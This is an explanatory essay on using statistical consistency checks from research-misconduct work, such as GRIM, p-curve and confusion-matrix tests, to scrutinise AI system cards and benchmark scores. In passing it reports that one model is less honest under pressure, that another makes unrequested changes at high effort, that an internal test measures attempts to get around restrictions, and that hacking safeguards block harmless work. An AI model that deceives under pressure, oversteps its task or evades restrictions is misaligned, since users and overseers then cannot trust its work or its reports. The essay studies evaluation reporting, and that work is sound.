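# Using statistical checks from research-misconduct investigations on AI evaluation reports

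## The checks, and the reports they would be used on

Forensic metascience is the practice of checking whether the numbers in a published study are consistent with one another and with the authors' stated methods. Misconduct investigators often cannot get an author's raw data, so they have developed tests that need only the published study. These tests check, for example, whether a reported average is possible for a sample of 20 people, whether too many results fall just on the favorable side of a threshold, and whether the last digits look made up.

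Companies that build AI models publish long reports on how their own models did in tests. Like readers of scientific papers, readers of these reports see scores but very little of what lies behind them. Whether statistical checks designed for scientific papers work here depends a good deal on what the reports contain.

### System cards

A system card, which some developers call a model card, is a developer's public report on a model's test results and risks, usually published around the day of the model's release. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) is one of the long ones, at over 200 pages. Its chapters cover weapons and other catastrophic risks, hacking, harmful requests, misbehaviour by the model itself, the model's welfare, and ordinary capabilities such as programming. Anthropic wrote it and ran most of the tests, and outside testers ran some.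 Anthropic publishes separate Risk Reports on the danger from all its models together, as its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) explains, while a system card deals with one new model and what it changes.

AI evaluation reports have no fixed format. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) gathers 22 model and system cards, some with dozens of quantitative tests and others with only a handful. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words. Even when two developers use the same benchmark (a standard test), they may use different versions, tools or settings.

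The reports contain plenty of text, but they usually leave out the underlying records: which questions the model got right on which attempt, the transcripts, and any results the developer obtained but did not use. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares several developers' reports on chemistry and biology tests with a reporting standard called STREAM. All of the reports gave few examples of the test material and little detail about elicitation, meaning the effort made to get a model's best performance on a test. There is a good reason for some of this secrecy, since sample questions about weapons could help someone build one.

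Outsiders cannot always fill the gap by repeating the test. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, found in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results in that card. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or proprietary methods, and others required very large amounts of computing or configurations that the company does not sell. Simula also said that such practices are common across the industry, and that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google did about model comparisons and test material leaking into training data.

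### What one number stands for

In the summary table of the Fable 5.1 card, the row for a benchmark called Terminal-Bench 4.0 has the entry "56% (61%)". The first figure is for Fable 5.1 and the one in brackets is for Mythos 5.1. Four pages later Anthropic gives enough detail to unpack the row:

| Model | Score | Runs | Attempts | Harness | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 60.9% | 10 | 660 | Claude Code | 1.9 |
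| Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 15 | 990 | Claude Code | 1.6 |
| Opus 5 | 52.3% | 15 | 990 | Claude Code | 1.6 |
| Fable 5 | 42.0% | 15 | 990 | Claude Code | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | not given | not given | Codex CLI | not given |

(Anthropic gives the standard error only as a range, 1.6 to 2 points for each of its own models. The figures in the last column come from the formula explained below, and they fit that range.)

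An item is one question or task in a test. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 items, all tasks that a model does by typing commands into a computer. A run is one pass of a model through all the items, so ten runs make 660 attempts. The score is the share of attempts that succeeded. The harness is the software, tools and prompts a model uses to take the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used a different harness from the other models, and Anthropic copied GPT-5.6 Sol's score from a public leaderboard. All five models worked at their maximum reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts.

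Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, with identical weights (the numbers that training produces), and differ only in their safeguards, the filters that stop the model from doing certain dangerous work. Yet their scores are 5.1 points apart. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post on the release, attributes the gap to anti-hacking safeguards that interfered with tasks involving no hacking. A score therefore measures the whole set-up, including the safeguards, rather than the model alone.

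The developer chooses that set-up, and the same card is full of such choices:

- *Effort.* The card's default is maximum effort. On FrontierCode, a programming test, Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort and got worse above it, because it made more changes that nobody had asked for. Anthropic reports the medium score, 63.6%.
- *Items.* ProgramBench has 200 tasks. Anthropic dropped 34 of them because the original program itself failed too many of the hidden tests, and scored the remaining 166.
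- *Grader.* On DRACO, a test of research reports, another AI model does the marking. The benchmark's usual grader was no longer available, so Anthropic used one of its own models. It warns that a change of grader can move scores by 10 to 25 points, though the ranking of the systems stays the same.
- *Measure.* On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Fable 5.1 scored 77.9 with partial credit and 41.7 without it.

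Anthropic disclosed each of these and gave a reason for most, and none looks improper. But a developer who tried every combination and reported only the most flattering one could publish an identical page. Evaluation Cards, a community project that collects test results in a common format, asks developers on its website to disclose seven such details for each score, including the harness version, the reasoning budget and the number of attempts.

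### Some statistics

A *proportion* is a count divided by a total. Mythos 5.1's 60.9% is what 402 successes in 660 attempts would give.

The *standard error* is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that endless repetition would give. For a proportion p from n attempts, the simple formula is sqrt(p(1−p)/n). With p = 0.609 and n = 660, this gives sqrt(0.609 × 0.391 / 660) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points. The measured score lands within two standard errors of the long-run score about 95% of the time.

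The formula works when every attempt is independent of the others, like tosses of one coin. Fifteen attempts at the same task are not independent, because a model that solves a task once will often solve it again. On a related test, Terminal-Bench-Science, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% over 700 attempts. The simple formula gives a standard error of 1.9 points for that score, but Anthropic puts it at 3.5 to 4.5 points in its card. Anthropic explains that a given model solves two-thirds of the tasks either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time, so most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the test.

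A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. For example, the simple formula gives the 5.1-point gap between Mythos and Fable a standard error of sqrt(1.9² + 1.6²), about 2.5 points, so the gap is roughly two standard errors wide. If the safeguards made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in one direction or the other about 4% of the time, so the p-value is 0.04. By convention, researchers call a result *significant* when its p-value is below 0.05. The probability that the gap is real also depends on how plausible it was to begin with, so a p-value of 0.04 does not imply a 96% chance that the gap is real.

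*Power* is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when it exists. If the safeguards really lower the score by five points, a comparison of this size would be significant only about half the time, so its power is about 50%. The other half of the time, a reader would see "no significant difference" despite the drop.

*Selective reporting* means choosing which results to publish after seeing them. If a developer tries ten equally good harness settings, each measured with a standard error of 1.6 points, and publishes the best score, that score will be about 2.5 points too high on average, even though the developer measured and reported it correctly. For comparison, Fable 5.1 leads Opus 5 by 3.5 points in the table.

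### Error, selection and invention

A published number can mislead in three quite different ways, and it matters which one a check is able to find.

*Honest error* is common and often small. Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) and the next day removed a quotation that had come from a different model. Two days after publishing its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026), it corrected the model's name on figures in three sections. It also corrected the effort level reported as Fable 5's best on one test from "max" to "high". These corrections are public because Anthropic keeps a dated list of changes at the front of its cards.

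Selective reporting can mislead readers even when every reported number is correct, because it omits results that would have changed their conclusions. It can also be unintentional, as when someone reruns a test to look for a bug after a disappointing score but not after a pleasing one.

*Invention* is writing down a result that no test produced.

Most of the checks look for either inconsistencies or anomalies. An *inconsistency* is a pair of printed facts that cannot both be true. An *anomaly* is a result that is possible but improbable under a stated model of honest reporting. A typing mistake can easily produce an inconsistency. Selective reporting generally doesn't, and if it shows up at all, it is as an anomaly across many results. Fabrication may produce either, or neither if it is done carefully.

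### The toolkit

The scientist James Heathers, who helped to devise several of the checks, collected them in a short free book, *An Introduction to Forensic Metascience* (Heathers, 2025). He writes that such analysis should "modify trust" in a paper by assessing its consistency and, according to the book's abstract, "is not designed to 'find fraud'". It sometimes does find fraud, and those are the cases people hear about. The statistician Harvey Motulsky notes in his *Book Review* of Heathers that finding an inconsistency does not automatically prove misconduct. This limited aim suits system cards, whose readers usually need to decide how much weight to put on a score.

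The checks fall into a few groups. Arithmetic checks test whether printed numbers are consistent with one another. They include adding up percentages and GRIM, which tests whether a mean or percentage is possible given the stated number of whole-number observations. Tests for selective reporting examine a whole set of results; the p-curve, for example, uses the distribution of significant p-values. Digit analysis looks for final digits that people tend to write when they make numbers up, and tests of spread look for results that are more alike than chance allows. Audits compare a publication with what its authors had planned. Investigators also examine images for duplication and manipulation, which has led to many retractions in biomedicine but is of little use on a table of benchmark scores.

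A limited web search in December 2026 found no study that had applied the whole toolkit to system cards, though one may exist. The closest work examines whether developers support and document their claims. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* rated 412 claims from 68 model cards on the Hugging Face website and 24 reports from HELM, a public benchmarking project. Only 38.1% of all the claims, and 26.3% of those about safety, were well supported. These ratings don't establish whether a claim is true, or whether a well-documented score was selected as the best of ten.

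### Two incentives

Developers want high scores on tests of commercial ability. Baack et al. (2026) observe that developers feature benchmark results prominently in system cards, press releases and company blogs with each new model. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra as "the best model for software engineering to date", and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) advertises "a new bar in coding, finance, and the sciences".

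Developers have reason to want low scores on danger tests, which measure whether a model could do serious harm or help someone else do it. A reassuring result is good publicity. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra, for example, describes the model as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than its predecessor. A worrying result can cost money. Under Anthropic's policy, a model that crosses a danger threshold needs safeguards strong enough to keep the risk low. The company acknowledges that Fable 5.1's hacking safeguards block some harmless uses, and if paddo is right, they also lowered a headline score by five points.

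Danger tests also leave more room for judgement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the biology results for Anthropic's next model in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished the task in the time allowed without the model. The simple standard error on that proportion is about ten percentage points. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the relevant threshold, but complained that nobody outside could tell what number would have crossed it. In the Fable 5.1 card, a version of the model without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people as targets. Those objections are sensible, but a reader cannot know whether Anthropic would have raised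 them against a low score.

An incentive to report favourable results justifies checking them but isn't evidence of misconduct. Anthropic also published plenty of unfavourable information in that card, including that Mythos 5.1 is "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models" and that the company had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

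### Four views

People who check research for a living could give at least four accounts of what an outsider can learn from the published record. They would disagree mostly about how much can be concluded from what was published.

The first view is that a report's own arithmetic can show that a number is wrong. If no whole number of successes out of 660 gives the printed percentage, the report contains an error, and readers can detect it without the raw data or a theory about motives.

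On the second view, this misses the more likely problem, since a developer can mislead by selectively reporting correct numbers. Selection shows up in the pattern across many results, so the checks should examine that pattern.

The third view is that even a pattern is hard to interpret without knowing what the developer set out to do. Comparing a report with earlier plans and versions gives better evidence, as the COMPare project did when it checked published medical trials against their registered plans. AI developers leave some records that allow such comparisons. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised it to clarify, among other things, which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model.

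The fourth view is that these checks examine the report, but people want to know about the model. A score can be arithmetically possible, part of an unremarkable pattern and faithful to a plan, and still be wrong because the grader was faulty or the answers had leaked. Only someone who runs the test again can find such errors.

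## First view: a report's own arithmetic can show that a number is wrong

A test of 41 questions, each marked right or wrong, has only 42 possible scores. If a developer publishes any other score, the report contains a mistake that anyone with a calculator can demonstrate. The developer can usually correct it in one sentence by giving the right number of questions or the right score.

### How GRIM works

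GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, devised it for psychology, where participants often answer questions on a scale of whole numbers, such as 1 to 7. The answers of 52 people must add up to a whole number, so their mean must be a whole number divided by 52. Suppose a paper gives that mean as 6.28. The check has four steps:

1. Multiply the printed mean by the number of people: 6.28 × 52 = 326.56.
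2. Round to the nearest whole number, 327. If the mean is right, this should be the total of all the answers.
3. Divide that total by the number of people and round to as many decimals as the paper uses: 327 / 52 = 6.29.
4. Compare the result with the printed mean. Here 6.29 differs from 6.28, and the next total down, 326, gives 6.27. No set of 52 whole-number answers has a mean of 6.28.

Brown and Heathers then searched recent issues of three leading psychology journals for articles containing the word "Likert", the name of this kind of scale. They examined 260 articles and set aside 189, mostly because they had no suitable data or their samples were too large for the check. Of the remaining 71, 36 contained at least one impossible mean, and 16 contained several.

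GRIM can detect an impossible mean but not its cause, so Brown and Heathers asked for the data behind the 21 worst articles. For nine of them, they received data or enough detail to settle the question. All nine articles contained reporting errors, and eight contained errors of the kind that GRIM detects. Most of the causes were mundane. Several articles stated the wrong number of participants, for instance because the count included people who had been excluded from the analysis. In one spreadsheet, a formula covered the wrong cells, so it treated one group's mean and standard deviation as two more participants in the other group. Two of the articles needed extensive corrections. Brown and Heathers had caused one of the apparent errors themselves by mistaking an average of several questions for a single question.

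The other 12 authors provided nothing usable, and five of them more or less refused. The nine who cooperated may make the whole group look more innocent than it is, because authors with something to hide had good reason not to reply.

Other numbers in a paper sometimes help to separate a typing error from something worse. Suppose two groups of 44 people have means of 5.36 and 4.77, and the author types 5.63 for the first. GRIM flags the 5.63. The paper also prints a t statistic, which measures the gap between the groups relative to the scatter within them. The author's software calculated it from the correct mean, so it is 2.31, whereas a mean of 5.63 would have given 3.36. The mismatch suggests a typing error. If the paper had printed 3.36, someone must have calculated it from a mean that no data could produce, which is much harder to explain innocently.

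### How far it reaches with percentages

A score on a pass/fail test is also a mean, because each item counts as 1 or 0. Percentages suit GRIM rather well. *GRIM*, the guide to this check in the free software package scrutiny, explains that a percentage has two extra decimal places: 61.3% is 0.613.

The check catches more errors when fewer of the printable scores are possible. With one decimal place, a report can print 1,001 different percentages, from 0.0 to 100.0. A test of n items has n + 1 possible scores, from 0 to n correct answers. If n is below 1,000, neighbouring scores are more than 0.1 points apart, so each rounds to a different printed value. The share of printable values that are possible is therefore (n + 1)/1,001, and a printable value picked at random fails the check with probability 1 − (n + 1)/1,001. With whole percentages, there are only 101 printable values, and the share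 is (n + 1)/101 until it reaches 100%.

| Items or attempts | Random errors detected, one decimal | Random errors detected, whole percentages |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98% | 83% |
| 41 | 96% | 58% |
| 100 | 90% | none |
| 500 | 50% | none |
| 660 | 34% | none |
| 990 | 1% | none |
| 1,000 | none | none |

The check can still catch some errors in large samples. Brown and Heathers give the example of 29.1% of 847 people, which is impossible because 246 people are 29.0% and 247 are 29.2%. But the check would catch a random error in a sample of that size only about 15% of the time. Checking many numbers improves the chance of finding an error. If a report contains five random errors on tests of 500 items, the chance that all five pass is about 3%.

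However, real errors are rarely random. A score copied from the wrong column passes because it is another model's real score on the same test. GRIM could not have found the wrong model name or the wrong effort level that Anthropic corrected in its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The best of ten honest runs also passes, because it is a real count of answers. Someone can also invent a score that passes by choosing a whole number of successes and dividing it by the total. The errors GRIM can find are mostly typing errors, rounding errors and wrong totals.

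### An example: FrontierMath Tier 4

The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of exceptionally difficult mathematics problems. According to its web page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, there are 43 problems, two of which are public. Unless Epoch states otherwise, its scores cover only the 41 private problems. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none.

OpenAI printed five scores on this test when it launched GPT-6 Astra, without giving the number of problems or runs.

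| Model | Printed score | Closest count out of 41 | That count as a percentage | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 | 97.56 | yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 36 | 87.80 | yes |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 36 | 87.80 | yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 34 | 82.93 | no |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 30 | 73.17 | yes |

Each problem is worth 2.4 percentage points, so counts are easier to read than percentages here. Astra missed one problem, the two Fable models missed five each, and Opus 5 missed 11.

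This check works only with the right total. Astra's 97.6% would be impossible out of all 43 problems, since 42 of 43 is 97.7% and 41 of 43 is 95.3%. A reader would also go wrong by using Tier 4's old total of 50, which was correct until Epoch AI removed seven problems in June 2026. With 50 problems, every score is an even whole percentage.

A reader who had never seen Epoch's page could also work out the likely number of problems from OpenAI's table alone. Among tests with fewer than 100 items, only those with 41 or 82 can produce both 97.6% and 87.8%, and 82 would be two runs of 41. This is useful because OpenAI has access to only a subset of FrontierMath, so a reader could not assume that the scores covered all 41 private problems.

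*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI edited the table on launch day, and that for some hours it showed 80.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 78% for Fable 5.1. These scores match 33 and 32 problems out of 41. GRIM can't show whether 78% or 87.8% is the right score for Fable 5.1, because both pass the test.

### False alarms

GPT-5.6 Sol's 83.0% is the only score in the table that fails the check. Solving 34 of 41 problems gives 82.9%, and solving 35 gives 85.4%. An average over multiple runs could be 83.0% only if there were at least 20 runs.

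More likely, someone rounded 82.93 to 83 and a table then displayed it as 83.0. This is a guess, but Forlini gives the score as 83%, and OpenAI mixes formats elsewhere in the same set of tables, with "70%" next to "78.5%" in the row for a hacking test. The score passes GRIM when printed as "83" but fails when printed as "83.0", so an added zero can make a correct score look impossible.

The same trap exists with ordinary means. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026), a short critique of how people use the check, includes the case of 16 participants with a mean of 3.4. That passes, while 3.40 fails. The critique sets out five conditions for using GRIM:

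- The observations are whole numbers.
- The printed mean is a direct average of them.
- The number of observations is correct.
- The number of decimal places is known.
- The rounding rule is known.

People often ignore these conditions. On PubPeer, a website for criticism of published papers, commenters have run GRIM on participants' average age, although researchers may record age in fractions of a year. A critic of some experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal flagged several means as impossible. The experimenters replied that each participant's score was itself an average of two or three ratings. The correct divisor was therefore two or three times the number of participants, which made some of the flagged means possible.

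The critique is too strict about rounding. It classes two means from groups of 40 people, 5.67 and 5.77, as "borderline failures". But a total of 227 gives exactly 5.675, which some software rounds up and some rounds down. Brown and Heathers accepted either result in such cases, so both means would pass their version of the test. (The journal later retracted the criticized study over concerns about its data and p-values, so the suspicion may have been justified, though this evidence for it was weak.) Such ties will occur in AI reports too. In the biology exercise that Mowshowitz discussed, 13 of 16 participants is exactly 81.25%, which Excel rounds to 81.3 and Python usually prints as 81.2.

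The critique's best advice is to state every GRIM result as a conditional. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the claim would be that 83.0% is impossible if the test had 41 equally weighted problems and OpenAI averaged fewer than 20 runs and rounded only once, to one decimal place. OpenAI could confirm or correct those conditions in one sentence, and nobody would mistake the claim for an accusation.

### Checks on the spread

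Three related checks use the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results scatter around their mean.

Anaya (2016) showed in *The GRIMMER test* that with whole-number data, only certain standard deviations are possible for a given mean. Anaya used a computer to list the possible values of the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. For example, suppose five people give whole-number answers with a reported mean of 1.0 and variance of 0.2. The mean passes GRIM, since the answers can add up to 5. The variance equals the average of the squared answers minus the square of the mean, so the squares would have to add up to 6. But a whole number and its square are either both odd or both even, so if the answers add up to an odd number, their squares must too. Since 6 is even, no five whole-number answers can have this mean and variance.

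DEBIT, the descriptive binary test, does the same for data that consist only of ones and zeros. One and zero are their own squares, so the variance for a proportion p is p − p², and the mean determines the standard deviation. The usual formula for a sample of size n is sqrt(p(1−p) × n/(n−1)), which gives 0.156 for Astra's 40 out of 41. If a report printed a standard deviation of 0.3 next to that score, at least one of the two numbers would be wrong.

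SPRITE (sample parameter reconstruction via iterative techniques) reconstructs entire data sets. The investigator enters the mean, the standard deviation, the number of people and the limits of the scale. The program starts from any set of answers with the right mean, then repeatedly raises one answer and lowers another until the standard deviation matches as well. Running this process many times produces a range of candidate data sets. Sometimes no data set fits, and sometimes the only ones that fit look very strange.

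Suppose ten experts rate a plan from 1 to 5, with a mean of 4.5. The largest possible standard deviation is 1.27, so a printed value of 1.5 must be wrong. A printed value of 1.27 is possible only if eight experts gave a 5, one gave a 4 and one gave a 1. A reader would then know that one expert gave the plan the lowest possible rating, even if the report's text discussed only the average.

SPRITE adds nothing on a pass/fail benchmark, because the number of passes already determines every summary of the results. It could be useful for graded scores, and for studies in which experts mark the work of people who had a model's help and people who did not. System cards would first have to report standard deviations and group sizes for those studies.

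### Scores that must agree with one another

Some results come as a set of related numbers, which can contradict one another even if each is possible by itself. This happens with classifiers, programs that sort items into classes, such as a filter that blocks harmful requests. Four counts describe the filter's performance: harmful requests blocked (true positives), harmful requests let through (false negatives), harmless requests let through (true negatives) and harmless requests blocked (false positives). Researchers rarely print the table of these counts, called a confusion matrix, and usually print several scores calculated from it.

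Kovács and Fazekas (2023), in *mlscorecheck*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A test set has 100 positive and 1,000 negative items. The printed sensitivity, the share of positive items the classifier found, is 0.81, so there were 81 true positives and 19 false negatives. The printed accuracy, the share of all items it classified correctly, is 0.8464, which is 931 out of 1,100. There were therefore 931 − 81 = 850 true negatives and 150 false positives. The F1 score, another common measure, must then be 2 × 81 / (2 × 81 + 150 + 19) = 0.4894. Any other F1 score would be inconsistent with the printed sensitivity and accuracy.

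The software package mlscorecheck automates this for 20 kinds of score. The method, as described by Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, is a search. The program goes through the possible combinations of true positives and true negatives and works out whether any of them would produce all the printed scores, allowing for rounding. In one example with 1,000 positive and 6,000 negative items there are about six million combinations, and only two fit the three printed scores. If the accuracy changes from 0.6801 to 0.6811, none fits. (The program has a shortcut. For each number of true positives it calculates which numbers of true negatives would work, so it needs about a thousand steps rather than six million.)

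Averaged scores are harder to check. If researchers split their data into five parts and average the five scores, there are far too many combinations to search. The program instead uses integer programming, a set of methods for finding whole-number solutions to linear inequalities. This works for only four of the scores, including accuracy and sensitivity.

Fazekas and Kovács say that their test has no false positives, because it does not rely on probabilities. This is true in a narrow sense. An inconsistency means that either the scores or the set-up assumed by the investigator is wrong. One highly cited paper on skin lesions failed the test because it used an unusual weighted definition of its scores, under which the inconsistencies disappeared. Fazekas and Kovács still counted the paper as inconsistent with the accepted definitions, which is fair, but a reader would have been mistaken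 to conclude that the authors had miscalculated.

Sometimes an investigator mainly wants to learn the set-up. Researchers have written many programs that trace the blood vessels in photographs of the retina, and they usually compare them on the same 20 test images. The retina appears as a disc in a rectangular picture, and about 30% of the pixels lie outside the disc, where there are obviously no vessels. Some researchers counted these pixels and others left them out, usually without saying which. A program that is right about 94% of the pixels inside the disc is right about 96% of the whole picture if it makes no mistakes outside. In an earlier study, Fazekas and Kovács tested the scores from 100 papers under both assumptions. About 30% of the scores fitted neither. The rest fitted only one, which revealed what each set of researchers had counted. Most of the published rankings included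 scores that were not comparable.

Fazekas and Kovács also used the method on a paper about predicting premature birth. Its data set had 38 positive and 262 negative records, plus artificial records added to the positive group. Artificial records are acceptable in training data, but they inflate the results if they also get into the test data. Fazekas and Kovács checked all 918 ways of distributing the original records over five test groups, and none could produce the printed scores. With the artificial records included, the scores became possible. Another team had earlier found this fault in 11 papers, but only by rebuilding and rerunning the methods. This is probably the best case for the first view, because arithmetic exposed a flaw in the experiment itself that made a method look better than it was.

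Plain mistakes are common in machine-learning papers as well. Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, checked 49 papers on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs. They found 262 inconsistent results out of 2,456, spread across 16 of the papers. For about 30% of the results, the papers gave too little information to check. Shepperd and colleagues allowed a margin for rounding, but they used an older tool, DConfusion, which according to Fazekas and Kovács can raise false alarms because it ignores the effects of averaging. The true number of errors may therefore be somewhat lower.

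The causes may be harmless. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the developers of DConfusion first tried it on some example papers, the papers' authors confirmed that the inconsistencies came from a typographical error. The audit also suggests that missing information is still a problem, since almost half of the 101 more recent papers it covered gave too little detail for other researchers to reproduce the work easily.

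### What gets in the way in system cards

Many of the numbers in a system card are out of reach for these checks. In some cases the reason is good practice.

Repeated runs make a score more precise, but they also make more scores possible. Three of Anthropic's models each made 990 attempts at Terminal-Bench 4.0. With that many attempts, 991 of the 1,001 percentages with one decimal place are possible, so passing GRIM, as all three scores do, is almost no evidence that they are correct. Mythos 5.1's score, from 660 attempts, also passes, which is only slightly stronger evidence.

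Anthropic did not give the number of runs behind GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 37.3% in the same comparison, but the check can narrow it down. If every run covered all 66 items, one to four runs cannot produce 37.3%, but five can, with 123 successes in 330 attempts. The score therefore probably comes from at least five runs.

GRIM can raise false alarms when readers overlook dropped tasks. Anthropic dropped 34 of ProgramBench's 200 tasks. With all 200, every score from a single run would end in .0 or .5, so a reader who missed the change would wrongly call most honest scores impossible. GRIM can also help detect undisclosed omissions. If a developer dropped tasks from a single-run test without saying so, its score would probably be impossible with the official number of tasks, and GRIM would flag it.

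Partial credit is a more basic obstacle, because the score is no longer based on a count of successes. Fable 5.1's 77.9 on OSWorld 2.0 is a partial-credit score. GRIM could still work if the benchmark gave credit in fixed steps. With quarter points, for example, a checker would use four times the number of items in the calculation. But the developer would have to state the steps, and the check would lose power faster as the test grew. OpenAI's tables for Astra also include a health test with scores adjusted for answer length, and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one number. A checker can verify a composite like that only by recalculating it from its parts and their weights.

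Reports often don't give the number of items. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the Astra system card doesn't give it for OpenAI's internal hallucination test.

Even then, a percentage can set a lower limit on the number of attempts. OpenAI reports a rate of 0.29% for GPT-5.6 Sol on another internal test, which measures how often a model tries to get around restrictions. If that figure is a simple proportion, the test had at least 339 attempts, the smallest number that can produce 0.29%, with one violation. Astra's rate on the same test was 0.00%, which is much stronger evidence of a low rate after hundreds of attempts than after 20.

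A report on a study with human participants may give the total number of people but not the size of each group. The guide to scrutiny has an example with 40 participants in two groups, with means of 4.71 and 5.3. A group of 20 cannot have a mean of 4.71, but splits of 17 and 23, 19 and 21, or 16 and 24 can produce both means. Anyone who tries enough splits will usually find one that works, so passing the check this way is weak evidence that the numbers are right.

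GRIM is most powerful on small tests with a single run and a stated number of items. In system cards, developers often already print the count for these tests, such as 13 of 16 participants, which leaves little to check. Where a card gives only a percentage, such as 97.6%, the developer could just as easily print "40 of 41" next to it so that readers don't have to reconstruct the count.

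## Second view: patterns across many results can show selective reporting

If a developer tries ten harness settings and publishes the best score, GRIM can't detect the selection from that score, but a pattern across many results may reveal it. Chance should produce some failures and narrow successes alongside the clear successes, in proportions that depend on the size of the effects and the precision of the tests. If a set of published results is far from any plausible mixture, some results are probably missing.

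### p-curve

Psychology journals mostly publish significant results, those with a p-value below 0.05. *P-Curve* (Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons, 2014) shows what readers can learn from those results alone. The p-curve is the distribution of the significant p-values in a set of studies, and its shape depends on whether the effects are real.

If an effect doesn't exist, 5% of studies will still give a p-value below 0.05, 4% below 0.04, and so on. Each band of 0.01 gets an equal share, so the curve of p-values is flat. If the effect does exist, low p-values are more common. Studies with 46% power produce about six p-values below 0.01 for every one between 0.04 and 0.05, and those with 79% power produce about 18. *P-hacking*, which means trying different analyses until one is significant, can tilt the curve the other way. People who do it tend to stop as soon as they get below 0.05, so their p-values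 cluster just under that threshold.

The simplest test is a count. If there is no effect, a significant p-value is equally likely to fall above or below 0.025, so five out of five below it would happen only about 3% of the time. Simonsohn and colleagues preferred a test that uses the exact values:

1. Divide each p-value by 0.05. For 0.001, 0.002 and 0.04, this gives 0.02, 0.04 and 0.8. Each figure is the probability that a significant p-value would be at least that low if there were no effect.
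2. Add up the natural logarithms of these figures and multiply by −2, which gives 14.7.
3. Compare the total with what chance would produce. Three studies of nonexistent effects would reach 14.7 only about 2% of the time, so these three probably include a real one.

This test may find nothing because there is no effect or because there are too few studies. Simonsohn and colleagues therefore also check whether the curve is flatter than studies with only 33% power would produce. The curve for p-values of 0.040, 0.045 and 0.049 is flatter than that, so the conclusion is that those studies "lack evidential value". With p-values of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02, neither test is conclusive.

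Simonsohn and colleagues tried the method on 20 experiments from a leading social psychology journal that reported results only after adjusting for some other variable. They suspected that many of the researchers had first tried the simpler analysis and found no significant result. The p-values did cluster towards 0.05. In 20 other experiments without this warning sign, low p-values were more common, although the curve looked much like the one expected from studies with 33% power.

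A curve with mostly low p-values shows that selective reporting can't be the only explanation for the results. But a few real effects can hide several false ones, and the curve doesn't show that the authors published everything. *What a Decade of P-Curve Tells Us About False-Positive Psychology* (2026), a post on Replication Index, a blog about the credibility of psychology, points out that p-curve does not test whether publication bias exists.

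### The excess-significance test

*An exploratory test for an excess of significant findings* (Ioannidis and Trikalinos, 2007) presents a more direct test for missing failures. An experiment with power 0.5 should produce a significant result half the time. Adding up the power of all the experiments in a set gives the expected number of significant results, which the test compares with the number reported. Ten independent comparisons with power 0.5 should produce about five significant results. The probability that all ten are significant is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000.

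Nobody knows the true power, so Francis (2013), in *Replication, statistical consistency, and publication bias*, estimates it from the published effects and flags a set of experiments if its number of significant results had a probability below 0.1. This estimate makes the test cautious, because a set with many significant results by luck also has large estimated effects, which raise the estimated power and make the results look less surprising. In a simulation of 1,000 honestly reported sets of ten experiments, the test flagged only five sets. Francis accepts that the test can still raise false alarms when the true effects differ between experiments.

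In at least two cases, the people under suspicion confirmed that results were missing. After Francis flagged a paper with five experiments, the team that wrote it called this a false positive but revealed a sixth experiment that had just missed significance. Another team acknowledged five unpublished experiments with weaker results. Both teams still thought their effects were real, and they may have been right.

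*P-curve vs. Excessive Significance Test* (Simonsohn, 2014) compares the two tests on a case where the answer was known. In a large replication project, 36 laboratories repeated a classic experiment on how people choose between risks, and 31 got a significant result. Simonsohn ran both tests on only those 31 results. The excess-significance test correctly detected that some results were missing (p = 0.03), while p-curve correctly indicated a real effect. Simonsohn considers only the second answer useful, because no scientist publishes every failure. *Should we buy what Greg Francis is selling?* (Etz, 2014) similarly objects that the excess-significance test confirms a bias that researchers already know about. This objection is only partly right for system cards. Developers surely run evaluations that they don't publish, but readers would like to know how developers choose which ones to publish.

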